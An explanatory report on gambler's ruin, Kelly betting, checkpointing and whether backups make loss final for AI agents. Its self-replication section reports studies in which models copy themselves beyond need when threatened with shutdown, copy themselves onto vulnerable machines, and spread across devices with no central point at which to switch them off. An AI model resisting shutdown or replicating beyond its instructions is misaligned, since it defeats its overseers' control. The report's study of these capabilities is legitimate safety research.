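# Whether ruin is final for AI agents that can be backed up and copied

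## Ruin as a final state, and why it is thought to penalise aggressive strategies

In the theory of gambling and insurance, ruin is a loss that leaves an agent with nothing to act with. A gambler with no money cannot place the next bet, and an insurer with no reserves cannot pay the next claim, so neither can earn back what is gone. This seems to imply that competing agents that take very large risks to grow fast will eventually lose everything, leaving only the more moderate ones.

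The lesson is less obvious for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as trading or buying computing time. An operator can store a copy of such a program, run other copies on machines far apart, and start a copy when the original fails. Whether this protects agents that take large risks from ruin depends partly on fairly simple mathematics and partly on what one counts as the agent.

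### A state with no way out

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random from state to state, where the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines a state as absorbing if it is impossible to leave. For a gambler, the state is the size of the fortune, and zero is absorbing because a gambler with no money cannot bet. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* points out that zero is the only absorbing state if the opponent is infinitely rich, since the game can then end only when the gambler runs out of money.

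Suppose a player starts with i units, bets one unit at a time at even money, and wins each bet with probability p, which is above one half. Her chance of eventual ruin is (q/p)^i, where q = 1 − p.

To derive the formula, let r be the chance that she ever falls one unit below her present fortune. With probability q she loses the next bet and falls one unit immediately. With probability p she wins and must then fall two units, which has probability r² because she must fall one unit twice. Hence r = q + pr², which has the solutions 1 and q/p. When p is above one half, r is q/p, because her fortune drifts upwards and she has some chance of never falling that one unit. To lose everything she must fall one unit i times, which has probability (q/p)^i. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, gets the same result by a longer route that also covers a player who stops at a target.

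With p = 0.6 the ratio q/p is two thirds. A player with one unit therefore faces ruin with probability 0.67, a player with five units with probability 0.13, and a player with ten with probability below 0.02. Good odds do not make ruin impossible, but they do not leave it certain either. (In a chain with finitely many states, where an absorbing state is always within reach, absorption is certain in the end. The gambler can escape only because her fortune has no ceiling.)

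In the formula, the chance of ruin depends on the size of the bet relative to the fortune. A player with ten units who bets five at a time is in the same position as one with two units who bets one at a time, so her chance of ruin is 0.44 instead of 0.02. Even small bets are dangerous when the player's edge is thin. Whelan (2025), in *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, calculates that a player who wins 50.5% of the time and stakes 1% of her initial wealth on each bet still has a 13.5% chance of ruin, however high she sets her target.

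Long shots raise the risk of ruin. Whelan takes an investor who risks 1% of her initial capital per trade, expects to gain 1% of the amount risked, and hopes to triple her money. If wins and losses are the same size, she is ruined about 13% of the time. If a win is twenty times the size of a loss but rare enough to keep the expected return per trade the same, she is ruined 64% of the time. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games*, by Guilmant, Luca and colleagues, studies players who choose among several bets, and stresses that maximising the expected fortune and minimising the risk of ruin are different aims. A bet that wins nine units one time in five, and otherwise loses one, has an expected gain of 1 unit, compared with 0.2 for the 60% coin. But a player who starts with five units is ruined with probability 0.40 on that bet, compared with 0.13 on the coin.

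### The growth rate and the Kelly fraction

Few players keep betting single units as their fortune grows. The natural alternative is to stake a constant share of whatever one has, and the classic analysis of this is Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). In it, a gambler hears the results of chance events over a private but noisy wire while he can still bet at the original odds, and he must decide how much of his money to stake on what he hears.

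If he stakes a share f of his wealth every time, each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds the fraction of wins settles near p, and the average change per round in the logarithm of his wealth settles near

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

This is the growth rate. (Kelly used logarithms to base two; the figures here use natural logarithms, so 0.02 means growth of roughly 2% a round.) Setting the derivative p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) to zero gives f = p − q. This share is the Kelly fraction, and from here on an "aggressive" strategy is one that stakes more than the Kelly fraction.

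For a coin that pays even money and comes up heads 60% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. The table is for a player who always bets on heads and starts with one unit of wealth.

| Share staked | Growth rate per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% (Kelly fraction) | 0.020 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 39% | about 0 | about 1 | about 1,800 |
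| 50% | −0.034 | 0.03 | about 13,800 |
| 100% | none: wealth is zero after the first loss | 0 | about 83 million |

The last two columns differ because a few very lucky runs account for most of the expected value. If a player bets half her money each round, a win and a loss leave her with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of what she had. If she bets 20%, they leave her with 96%. She wins more often than she loses, which is enough to make up for the 4% loss but not the 25% loss. Betting half therefore shrinks her typical fortune by about 3% a round, even though her expected fortune grows by 10%.

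Staking everything on every round, the extreme case, gives the highest expected wealth of any strategy, as Kelly noted, but a gambler who never stops goes broke with probability one. With the 60% coin, the first loss comes after two and a half rounds on average, and the chance of getting through ten rounds without a loss is 0.6%.

### Being wiped out and falling behind

The bottom two rows of the table show different kinds of failure. The player who stakes everything reaches zero, which is an absorbing state: once there, she cannot leave it. The player who stakes half gets poorer but never reaches zero, because she always keeps half of what she has, so she could still recover by changing her strategy.

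Thorp (2006) notes in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that if wealth is infinitely divisible, someone who bets a fixed share below 100% cannot be ruined in the gambler's-ruin sense. Thorp therefore gives the word a second meaning, under which a player is ruined if her wealth is sure to fall below any positive amount, however small. This happens when she bets more than the share at which the growth rate falls to zero, which is about 39% for the 60% coin. An aggressive player who bets between 20% and 39% still sees her wealth grow without limit, but more slowly than a Kelly bettor's and with larger swings.

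Thorp's second meaning of "ruin" is reasonable for a gambler who will never change her strategy, but it is awkward for asking what a backup can repair, because a player whose capital is shrinking can still act. This report therefore keeps to the narrow sense.

In practice the two penalties meet when there is a minimum bet, because a slow decline can leave a player with too little to keep staking her chosen fraction. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) reports an experiment with this coin. Each of 61 people, mostly students of finance and economics and young finance professionals, got $25 and half an hour, enough for about 300 flips, with a minimum bet of one cent. A player with four cents or less can no longer stake 20%. This hardly matters for someone who starts at $25 and keeps to the Kelly fraction. At 20% stakes the expected value of 1/wealth stays the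 same from one flip to the next (0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1), so her chance of ever shrinking to a given fraction of her starting wealth is at most that fraction, and four cents is 1/625 of $25. The minimum matters much more to a player who stakes half her money each time. Her typical fortune drops below two cents, too little for her to bet half, after around 210 flips, well within the half hour.

Of the 61 real players, 18 staked their whole balance on a single flip at some point, and 28% went bust. Haghani and Dewey count anyone who finished with less than $2 as bust, so the figure includes both people who had nothing and people who had a little money left and could have kept betting. This distinction matters a good deal for an agent that goes on acting, though it made little difference to the players because their session was over.

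### The argument from competition

When many agents with different appetites for risk play this game repeatedly, what each can do in a round depends on what it has left from the last. Agents that stake everything drop out at their first loss. Those that stake half see their wealth shrink over time, and those that stake 30% keep growing but fall steadily behind those that stake 20%. Kelly proved the central step of this argument for two gamblers in a game that never ends. With probability one, the gambler who stakes the growth-maximising share eventually gets ahead of one who stakes any other fixed share, and stays ahead. Thorp reports a later, stronger result that also covers rivals whose stakes vary. On this view, competition selects against aggressive agents because they either die out more often or grow more slowly than their rivals.

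The forum post *kelly betting vs expectation maximization* illustrates this with a bettor called Bob, who always agrees to another round because each one raises his expected winnings. If the game has no time limit, he is certain to end with nothing.

Timid agents do not win this competition either. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues for training AI systems to be cautious about resources. It counts very cautious systems' reluctance to invest in risky assets as a safety advantage, because they could hardly grow their wealth. If that is right, such systems would stay small in a competitive market, which favours strategies between the timid and the aggressive.

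Even without backups, the argument that ruin penalises aggressive strategies depends on a long game. Kelly conceded that if play stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke. Haghani and Dewey simulated their own game, which lasted 300 rounds and capped winnings at $250. A player who staked 10% to 20% of their money each time reached the cap about 95% of the time. One who staked 40%, just above the level at which wealth starts to shrink in the long run, still reached it about 70% of the time, about as often as one who staked 5%.

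It also requires the danger to keep up with the agent's growing wealth. riceissa gives a counterexample in *riceissa comments on Meetup Notes*, where a cautious agent with $30 always refuses a repeated bet and a bolder one accepts it. The bold agent has at least a one in eight chance of dying, because it may lose the first three tosses. If it survives, it accumulates money while the cautious agent stays at $30, so the bold survivors soon dominate even though death is final. Similarly, the player who bets single units on the 60% coin, starting with five, has a 13% chance of ruin. Nearly all of that risk comes early, because ruin becomes less likely as her winnings grow. Losing that share of agents once does not stop a strategy from spreading. Finality reliably eliminates aggressive agents only when they keep raising their stakes as they grow, as the all-in bettor does.

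It is also not settled that the Kelly bettor will win. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) model investors under evolutionary pressure and find that when success depends on wealth relative to other investors, the Kelly criterion is optimal only under certain conditions.

### The reply: software need not stay ruined

The reply is that ruin need not be final. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider an entity that faces a fixed chance of destruction in every period and is therefore certain to perish eventually. They propose keeping copies in different places and replacing each lost copy from a survivor, which makes total loss far less likely so long as no single event can destroy all the copies. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person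 called Shriya who is killed in a parachuting accident and restored a week later from a five-month-old backup. He suggests that having a backup may be why she was so willing to jump.

If there is any chance of moving from zero back to a positive fortune, zero is not an absorbing state of the Markov chain, and the ruin formula no longer gives the probability of a permanent end. But a parachute accident and a lost bet destroy different things. Shriya loses her body and five months of memories, and the restored Shriya gets her possessions back. An agent that stakes everything on the coin and loses still has its program but has no money, and a backup of the program does not restore the money. To play again, the agent needs somebody to provide seed capital, the resources with which a restored agent starts.

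The reply also doesn't affect the second penalty. The half-staker was never wiped out, so there is nothing to restore. If she does reach the minimum stake and someone restarts her with another $25, the new fortune will typically shrink at the same 0.034 a round. Many copies betting on separate coins and sharing the results could change the growth rate, but through pooling rather than restoration. Rivals may also have taken over a restarted agent's share of the market in the meantime.

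Whether ruin is final therefore depends on two things. The first is what has been lost, which may be a single running instance, the whole lineage (all the running copies and backups of one agent), or the capital the agent had to act with. Any of these can be lost while the others remain.

It also matters whose loss it is. For Schwitzgebel, this can be a matter of degree. A restoration that loses five months is something like amnesia, while one from a backup made in early childhood would be much more like death. The answer also depends on what the agent cares about. *Risk-Averse AIs* distinguishes instances that value resources going to other instances with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as much as their own from instances that do not value them at all. For the first kind, losing a stake is a setback if another copy is still operating, but for the second it may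 be final no matter how many copies continue. An owner who paid for the stake loses the money either way.

When an agent loses everything it has staked, we need to ask which of the instance, the lineage and the capital has entered a state that it cannot leave. We also need to ask whether that state is final for the instance that made the bet, for the copies that share its goal, or for whoever must pay for another start.

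## What it takes to restore an AI agent, and who can do it today

Only some parts of an AI agent are files, so restoring one after a failure requires a machine to run it on, accounts that still work and money to pay the bills, as well as a stored version of the agent. A backup is a stored version that is not running, while a copy is another running instance with the same weights, instructions and goal.

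### The parts of an agent

| Part | What it is | Does a stored file bring it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | Yes, for whoever has the file |
| Program and instructions | Software that connects the model to its tools, and text that sets its goal and manner | Yes |
| Memory | Notes, logs and to-do lists | Yes, up to the last save |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys for accounts | Only if the other side still accepts them |
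| Computing power | Processors to run the model on | No |
| Money | Balances the agent can spend or stake | No |
| Standing with others | Customers, contracts, reputation | No |

The weights are by far the largest file. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model of 122 billion parameters whose weights take up about 119 GB. The rest can be tiny. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, keeps an agent's instructions and personality in a few text files that total around 50 KB, less than a two-millionth of the size of those weights. Anyone can download the program again.

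Memory is usually small too, but losing it can make an agent perform worse. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had small models try to get a model running on a new device, and let them leave notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later ones up to 84%. An agent restored with its weights but without its notes would presumably start again near the lower figure.

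A stored password opens an account only as long as the bank, exchange or cloud company accepts it. An owner who shuts down a misbehaving agent may well also cancel its passwords, and then even a perfect backup would be locked out of the accounts.

Copying an agent doesn't copy its money. If somebody copies an agent with $25 in its account, the two agents share that $25. Both have the password, so either can stake all of it.

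Computing power is a running expense. Air and colleagues put the price of renting the two high-end processors that their 119 GB model needs at $5 to $8 an hour, and the price of the single older processor that runs a smaller model at $1 to $2. The $25 that each player received in Haghani and Dewey's coin game would run the large model for three to five hours and the small one for half a day to a day. If an agent pays its own rent and loses all its money on a coin toss, it soon loses its machine too. The instance then stops, even though its files are undamaged.

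### A restoration, step by step

Suppose an agent with $25 is playing the coin game from a rented machine, staking 20% of its money each time, and the machine breaks down.

First, something outside the agent has to detect the failure. Commonly, the agent's program sends a regular signal to a second program, a supervisor, which acts when the signals stop. This catches crashes but not errors that leave the agent running, such as a false balance in its notes, because the signals continue.

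The supervisor then needs a clean checkpoint, which is a backup of the agent's state at one moment from which work can resume. The newest one may be unusable. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, point out that a fault can be detected while the system is saving, which spoils that checkpoint and forces a return to the previous one. They conclude that operators should keep more than one. If the false balance was in the agent's notes for three days before anybody noticed, every checkpoint from those days contains it.

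Restoring an agent also takes hardware. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013), a study of large computing jobs, accounts for two delays after a failure. The first is downtime, while the machine reboots or someone sets up a spare, and the second is recovery time, while the machine reads the last checkpoint. An operator with a spare standing by can keep the downtime short, but if nobody has reserved a machine, or nobody will pay for one, the downtime has no upper limit.

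Loading 50 KB of text takes a fraction of a second. Transferring the 119 GB of weights takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the software that runs the model must then start up. In Air and colleagues' experiments, producing a full working copy on another machine took 30 to 60 minutes.

When the restored agent logs back in to its accounts, its notes may not match them. If the checkpoint was saved when the agent had $25 and it later lost a $5 bet, its notes will list a balance of $25 but the account will hold $20, because restoring the notes does not reverse the bet.

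Last, the agent repeats the work that it did after the checkpoint. This only slows a calculation, but it can do harm when the agent acts in the world, because the first attempt may have taken effect. Suppose the agent stakes the Kelly fraction, $5 of its $25, on the next toss, and the machine fails before the agent records the bet. The restored agent finds no record and places the bet again. It now has $10, or 40% of its money, on one toss, which is just above the share at which long-run growth falls to zero. Payment systems often guard against this by numbering each order and ignoring repeats, but an agent cannot count on everyone it deals with to do so.

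A backup is a file on a disk, so a person, a supervisor or another running copy has to carry out each step of restoring it. Sandberg and Armstrong's scheme, in which survivors replace lost copies, therefore needs a running survivor or supervisor. If every copy has stopped and only files remain, the lineage still exists but can do nothing until somebody outside restarts it.

Whoever can restore an agent also needs a reason to do so. The owner of an agent that was earning money when its machine failed has an obvious reason. The owner of an agent that staked everything and lost might restart it with new seed capital, or might decide that the agent was a bad idea, even if the backup is just as good.

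### How often to save

A failure destroys the work an agent has done since its last save, so saving more often leaves less work to repeat but takes more time. The Young–Daly rule gives the interval between saves that loses the least time overall. Young proposed it in 1974, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) describes how Daly later refined it to account for recovery time.

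Saxena and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, give a short derivation. Let S be the time that one save takes, F the average time between failures, R the time that recovery takes, and T the interval between saves. Between one failure and the next there are F/T saves, which cost (F/T) × S. The failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so T/2 of work is lost. The total loss per failure is

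L(T) = FS/T + T/2 + R.

Setting the derivative −FS/T² + 1/2 to zero gives

T = √(2FS).

If a save takes 5 minutes and a failure comes every 3 hours, the best interval between saves, T, is √(2 × 180 × 5), or about 42 minutes. For each failure, the system then spends 21 minutes saving and 21 minutes repeating work. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval. The total would rise to 95 minutes per failure if the system saved every 10 minutes, with 90 minutes spent saving, or only every 3 hours, with 90 minutes spent repeating work.

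This version leaves out recovery time because it does not depend on the interval. Recovery time matters slightly if the aim is to maximise the share of time spent on useful work. For that aim, Saxena and colleagues' formula gives an interval of 49 minutes instead of 42 if recovery takes 10 minutes.

The rule is an approximation. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that it holds only when the time between failures is much longer than the time a save takes, and that it assumes both times stay constant. The paper recommends using the result as a starting point and experimenting with different intervals.

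Studies disagree somewhat about how often to save when errors stay hidden for a while. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when an error takes longer to detect than the usual interval between saves, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that the original rule still holds, provided that the time between errors is long compared with the time it takes to detect and repair them.

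The second answer looks right. All the work done between an error and its discovery is worthless however often the system saved it, so the delay adds the same amount to the loss whatever the interval between saves. Saxena and colleagues' formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so it counts the delay as zero when the interval is longer than the delay. A long delay does, however, increase the number of checkpoints an operator needs to keep. With saves every 42 minutes and errors that can go unnoticed for three days, the operator needs the last hundred or so to be sure that one is clean.

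A failure every three hours is a realistic figure for a very large job. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, or one every 3.1 hours. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and staff had to make a major intervention only three times. The interruptions were frequent because there were so many processors. According to *Optimal Checkpointing Period*, a group of N identical machines fails, on average, N times as often as one machine. At Meta's rate, each processor would go nearly six years between failures.

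Meta reported that more than 90% of the time went into effective training. Saves, repeated work and restarts therefore took less than 19 minutes per interruption, whereas the rule predicts 42 minutes, plus recovery, for five-minute saves. Meta's saves probably stopped the work for much less than five minutes, since by the rule a total loss of under 19 minutes requires stops of less than a minute. Saxena and colleagues note that large systems do most of their saving in the background, so a save lasting several minutes typically stops the job for only seconds.

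Training constantly changes a model's weights, so the system has to keep saving them, but an agent that uses a finished model has only its notes to save. If saving them takes one second and the agent's one machine fails every 30 days, the rule gives an interval of 38 minutes between saves. The agent then loses about 38 minutes of work a month, or less than 0.1% of its time. A betting agent should save more often, before and after each bet, because the rule accounts for lost time but not for the cost of placing a bet twice. Even then, almost all of the cost of a failure comes from things the checkpoint doesn't contain, such as a lost stake, rather than from lost work.

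### Agents that carry their model and agents that rent it

Who can restore an agent depends largely on who has the weights. Some developers publish theirs, making their models "open-weight". The operator of an open-weight agent can store all of its files and start it on any machine with suitable processors, without asking permission. An operator who loses the weights can usually download them again from a public site.

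Many other agents run on a model whose weights its developer has not released. The agent's program sends each request to the developer, which runs the model on its own machines. The agent's own files may take up only 50 KB, and an operator can back them up in a hundred places for almost nothing, but the agent cannot run from any of those backups without the developer's model. When Air and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the models could not copy their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead.

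The company that provides the model may close the customer's account or retire the model, or a government may order it to cut off access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Backups on several continents would not help a foreign customer whose agent relied on one of those models, because the provider can stop every copy with a single decision.

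The customer could still use the agent's files with a different model. The agent would keep its instructions, notes and accounts, and might carry on with the same task. It would not strictly be a copy, because its weights would be different, and it might follow the same instructions differently. For example, an agent that sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion could keep that written rule but calculate the bets less accurately. The extent to which it is the same agent is a matter of degree, much as Schwitzgebel argues about people restored from old backups.

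When an agent runs on a company's model, no one party has a complete backup. The customer has the program, the instructions and the notes, and the developer has the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic publicly committed to preserving the weights of all the models it has released, for at least as long as the company exists. This removes one way a loss could become final, since nobody can restore a model whose weights no longer exist. But the commitment does not require Anthropic to keep running old models, so a customer whose agent depended on a retired one has to wait for the company to start it again or move to another model.

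Thousands of people may have an open-weight agent's weights, but perhaps only one of them has its notes and passwords. If that person's disk fails, nobody can restore the agent, even though anyone can still run the model.

### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

In all these cases, a person, or a program that a person set up, restores the agent. A lineage of agents would be much harder to wipe out if its copies could replace one another without help, and several research groups have tested parts of that ability.

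The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, was an early attempt to measure whether AI models can replicate themselves. It divides the problem into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting them to run on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines for long periods. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. In 15 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 families.

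The models were good at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They never passed the kind of identity check that banks use, and they struggled to set up lasting installations. The institute tested each ability separately, mostly with simulated services. It argued that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but did not claim that a model that passes them all can.

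These results are now out of date. Air and colleagues cite later figures from the institute, in which measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously in those tests.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether models would copy themselves when their instructions did not mention copying. They put 21 models in charge of a service on a cluster of computers and ran ten trials per model in each of two scenarios. In one, the service had more requests than it could handle, and the agent could start more instances of itself. In the other, an outside process kept shutting down the agent's instances. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to replicate without restraint.

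A model's behavior in one scenario poorly predicted its behavior in the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than it needed when the service was overloaded, but it made too many in nine trials out of ten when its instances were being shut down. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B made too many in every overload trial and in none of the shutdown trials.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a threat to an agent's survival can override its instructions, but part of their evidence is weak. They told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use the cluster's resources, and it copied itself in two trials out of ten. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, it copied itself in three.

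The new copies were often of no use. In the shutdown scenario, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode switched on started new instances in all ten trials, but in only one did it create a separate installation that the shutdowns would not reach. The common mistake was to add instances to the installation that was already being shut down. This put the new copies in the same failure domain as the old ones, so one event could disable them all.

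The researchers had given the agents control of the cluster, so the agents did not have to find or pay for machines. Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the weights, but some of their tests used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran on their providers' machines throughout. When those agents multiplied, the new instances still depended on the same provider.

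In February 2026, the same laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It tests thirteen newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and adds a scenario in which the agent is under constant threat of termination. An agent succeeds if it makes a working replica on another machine without human supervision. The replica does not have to support itself or last for any length of time.

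Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade instructed open-weight models to copy themselves onto deliberately vulnerable machines. The models succeeded in up to 33% of the attempts in which they did not refuse, and some of the copies made further copies. But the researchers supplied the machines, and they ended the longest chain of copies after three steps.

All these tests used servers or computer clusters. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, considers cheap household devices instead. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware the researchers tried. They also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The split model worked, but at 0.39 tokens (word fragments)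 per second, it would take about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of text.

Another experiment by Zhou and Freeman tested the whole copying process on a closed network of eight simulated devices. Only one of the open-weight models they tested completed it: GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached all eight devices in four out of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

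The set-up was much easier than the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the study's stated limits. The simulated devices required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound. They were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, which ran on a separate server. This second limit is more serious here because, as long as the copies need that server, switching it off stops the spread. Zhou and Freeman see the lack of a central point to shut down as the great advantage of such a replicator, but that advantage has not yet been demonstrated.

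Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment showed no self-replication at all, because the researchers' own software launched the agents and the agents had explicit instructions to spread. This is a good objection to the idea that models are about to escape on their own initiative. It is weaker against the narrower claim that someone could deliberately build a self-restoring agent, because that person would also launch the agent and tell it to spread.

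The most recent evidence on small models is mixed. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested whether 34 models could write a self-replicating program. Five leading models and two open-weight ones of about 30 billion parameters wrote programs whose copies could themselves make working copies. None of the smaller models run on the researchers' own machines succeeded. The two open-weight models' success suggests that Zhou and Freeman's forecast is not far-fetched, although writing such a program is a different task from carrying out the whole process on a network of devices.

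None of the trials on clusters, servers or simulated devices required a copy to earn money for its upkeep, or to last for months while its owners, its hosts or the police tried to remove it. Even the single older processor in Air and colleagues' estimate costs at least $720 a month to rent. Only *RepliBench* tested raising money, in a separate exercise with simulated donors.

A replicator on other people's television boxes would avoid the rent, because the boxes' owners would pay for the hardware and electricity. Zhou and Freeman think it would spread slowly, doubling every few days, and be hard to shut down. If they are right, a lineage could stay in existence with no money, though it would still have nothing to bet on the coin.

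## How the prospect of restoration changes what ruin costs the agent

How much risk an agent should take depends partly on how much it could lose. An agent that expects somebody to restart it has less to lose than one for which ruin is final. To work out how much less, we can start with an agent that is never restarted.

### An agent that stops at zero

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent with a budget that each action raises or lowers. When the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop and earns nothing in the remaining rounds. The agent maximises its total expected reward over a set number of rounds and has no instruction to seek or avoid risk, but it still becomes cautious in some situations and reckless in others.

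The reason lies in what a budget of b is worth to the agent at round t:

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v_{t+1}(b′)

Here R is the reward from the next action, and the sum runs over every positive budget b′ that the agent might have afterwards. The expression max(−b, R) caps the agent's loss at its current budget b. An agent with 10 points that makes a 100-point mistake loses only 10, so the cap encourages risk. The sum is the reward the agent can expect in later rounds. An agent that runs out of budget loses all of this later reward, which discourages risk.

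Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10 points and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The user leaves when the goodwill is gone. The assistant can do three things:

| Action | Possible results | Average reward with ample goodwill | Average reward with 10 points left |
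|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme, very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has plenty of goodwill, the moderate answer is best. With only 10 points of goodwill and one round left, it loses the same 10 points in either kind of failure, so it prefers the extreme answer, which fails half as often. In the last round, this holds for any budget below 50 points. The assistant also expects to gain more from that round with 10 points than with 100, because it has less to lose.

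Losing the user matters more when many rounds remain. An assistant with 20 points or fewer could lose the user by giving either kind of answer, so it keeps asking for more detail until it has a safe margin, and then gives moderate answers. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' calculations, the assistant gives up the risky answer at low budgets only when somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds remain.

A rough calculation shows why so many rounds must remain before asking repeatedly is the better choice. From 10 points, the assistant needs eleven rounds of asking to get above 20. One extreme answer followed by one question would get it there in two rounds, with a 5% chance of losing the user. Taking the nine extra rounds loses about 63 points, at 7 points a round. The expected loss from a 5% chance of losing the whole future is that large only when about 180 rounds remain.

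Jarne Ornia and colleagues also compare their agent with a benchmark that earns the best average reward in every round and never has to stop. Because of the cap, the agent beats the benchmark when its budget is small and few rounds are left. Over longer periods the agent falls behind because it avoids risk, but the gap closes as its budget grows.

The cap protects only the agent. When an assistant with 10 points makes a 100-point mistake, the other 90 points of harm fall on the user or the owner. A heavier penalty does not help, since the assistant would still lose only 10 points if the penalty were 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the owner has to reward a safe alternative instead. With 10 points and one round left, raising the reward for a neutral result by more than 8 points would make asking for detail the best choice. This works because asking never leads to the same results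 as an extreme answer. A bonus for satisfied users would not single out the moderate answer in this way, because extreme answers can also satisfy users and would become more attractive too.

Their other remedy is to have the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra rounds it needs to consider rises with the value of its future and falls with the difference in safety between the two actions. Both remedies come from a model with one resource, known odds and a perfectly rational agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that such fixes could have side effects in practice.

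### Adding restoration

The following extension of the model is this report's own. Let V(b) be what a budget of b is worth to the agent, counting both the budget itself and whatever the agent expects to earn with it. Suppose that after ruin somebody restarts the agent with probability r, after a delay of d rounds, with seed capital b₀. Let γ, a number slightly below one, be the factor by which each round of delay reduces the value of a reward. Ruin then costs the agent

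V(b) − rγ^d V(b₀)

instead of V(b). Losses are still capped, but the agent no longer loses its whole future, so restoration makes risk more attractive.

In the simplest case, a budget is worth its face value and there is no delay. An agent with 100 can make a bet that either wins 50 or loses everything. If p is the chance of ruin, the agent should accept when (1 − p) × 150 + p × r × b₀ is at least 100, that is, when p is at most 50/(150 − r × b₀).

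| Chance of a restart | Seed capital | Highest chance of ruin the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% |
| 90% | 20 | 38% |
| 100% | 20 | 38% |
| 90% | 80 | 64% |

In this example, seed capital affects the limit more than the backup does. Making the restart certain raises the limit by only about half a percentage point, while raising the seed capital from 20 to 80 raises it by 26 points. The two enter the formula only as a product, but a well-run backup may already bring the chance of a restart close to 100%, while the seed capital can be anything from nothing to the full budget. Delay also lowers the limit, from 64% to 52% if the restart with 80 comes 30 rounds later and γ is 0.99.

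Generous seed capital can even make ruin profitable. A 90% chance of restarting with 20 is worth 18, so an agent with only 10 left would gain by going broke. An owner who always restarts failed agents with the same sum therefore gives the worst-performing agents the strongest reason to gamble.

The owner does not share in this gain, because the seed capital is the owner's money. If the chance of ruin is 50%, the agent that expects to restart with 80 accepts the bet, even though the bet turns the owner's 100 into 75 on average. Restoration also makes planning further ahead less effective as a remedy. An assistant whose departing users always came back with 10 points of goodwill would have little reason to ask for more detail, no matter how many rounds remained.

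Ranking seed capital above the backup assumes that the agent values a budget in proportion to its size. An agent that values the logarithm of its wealth, and so bets the Kelly fraction, regards permanent ruin as infinitely bad. It will not stake everything on the 60% coin even if a restart is 99.9% certain, so the reliability of the backup matters more to it than seed capital.

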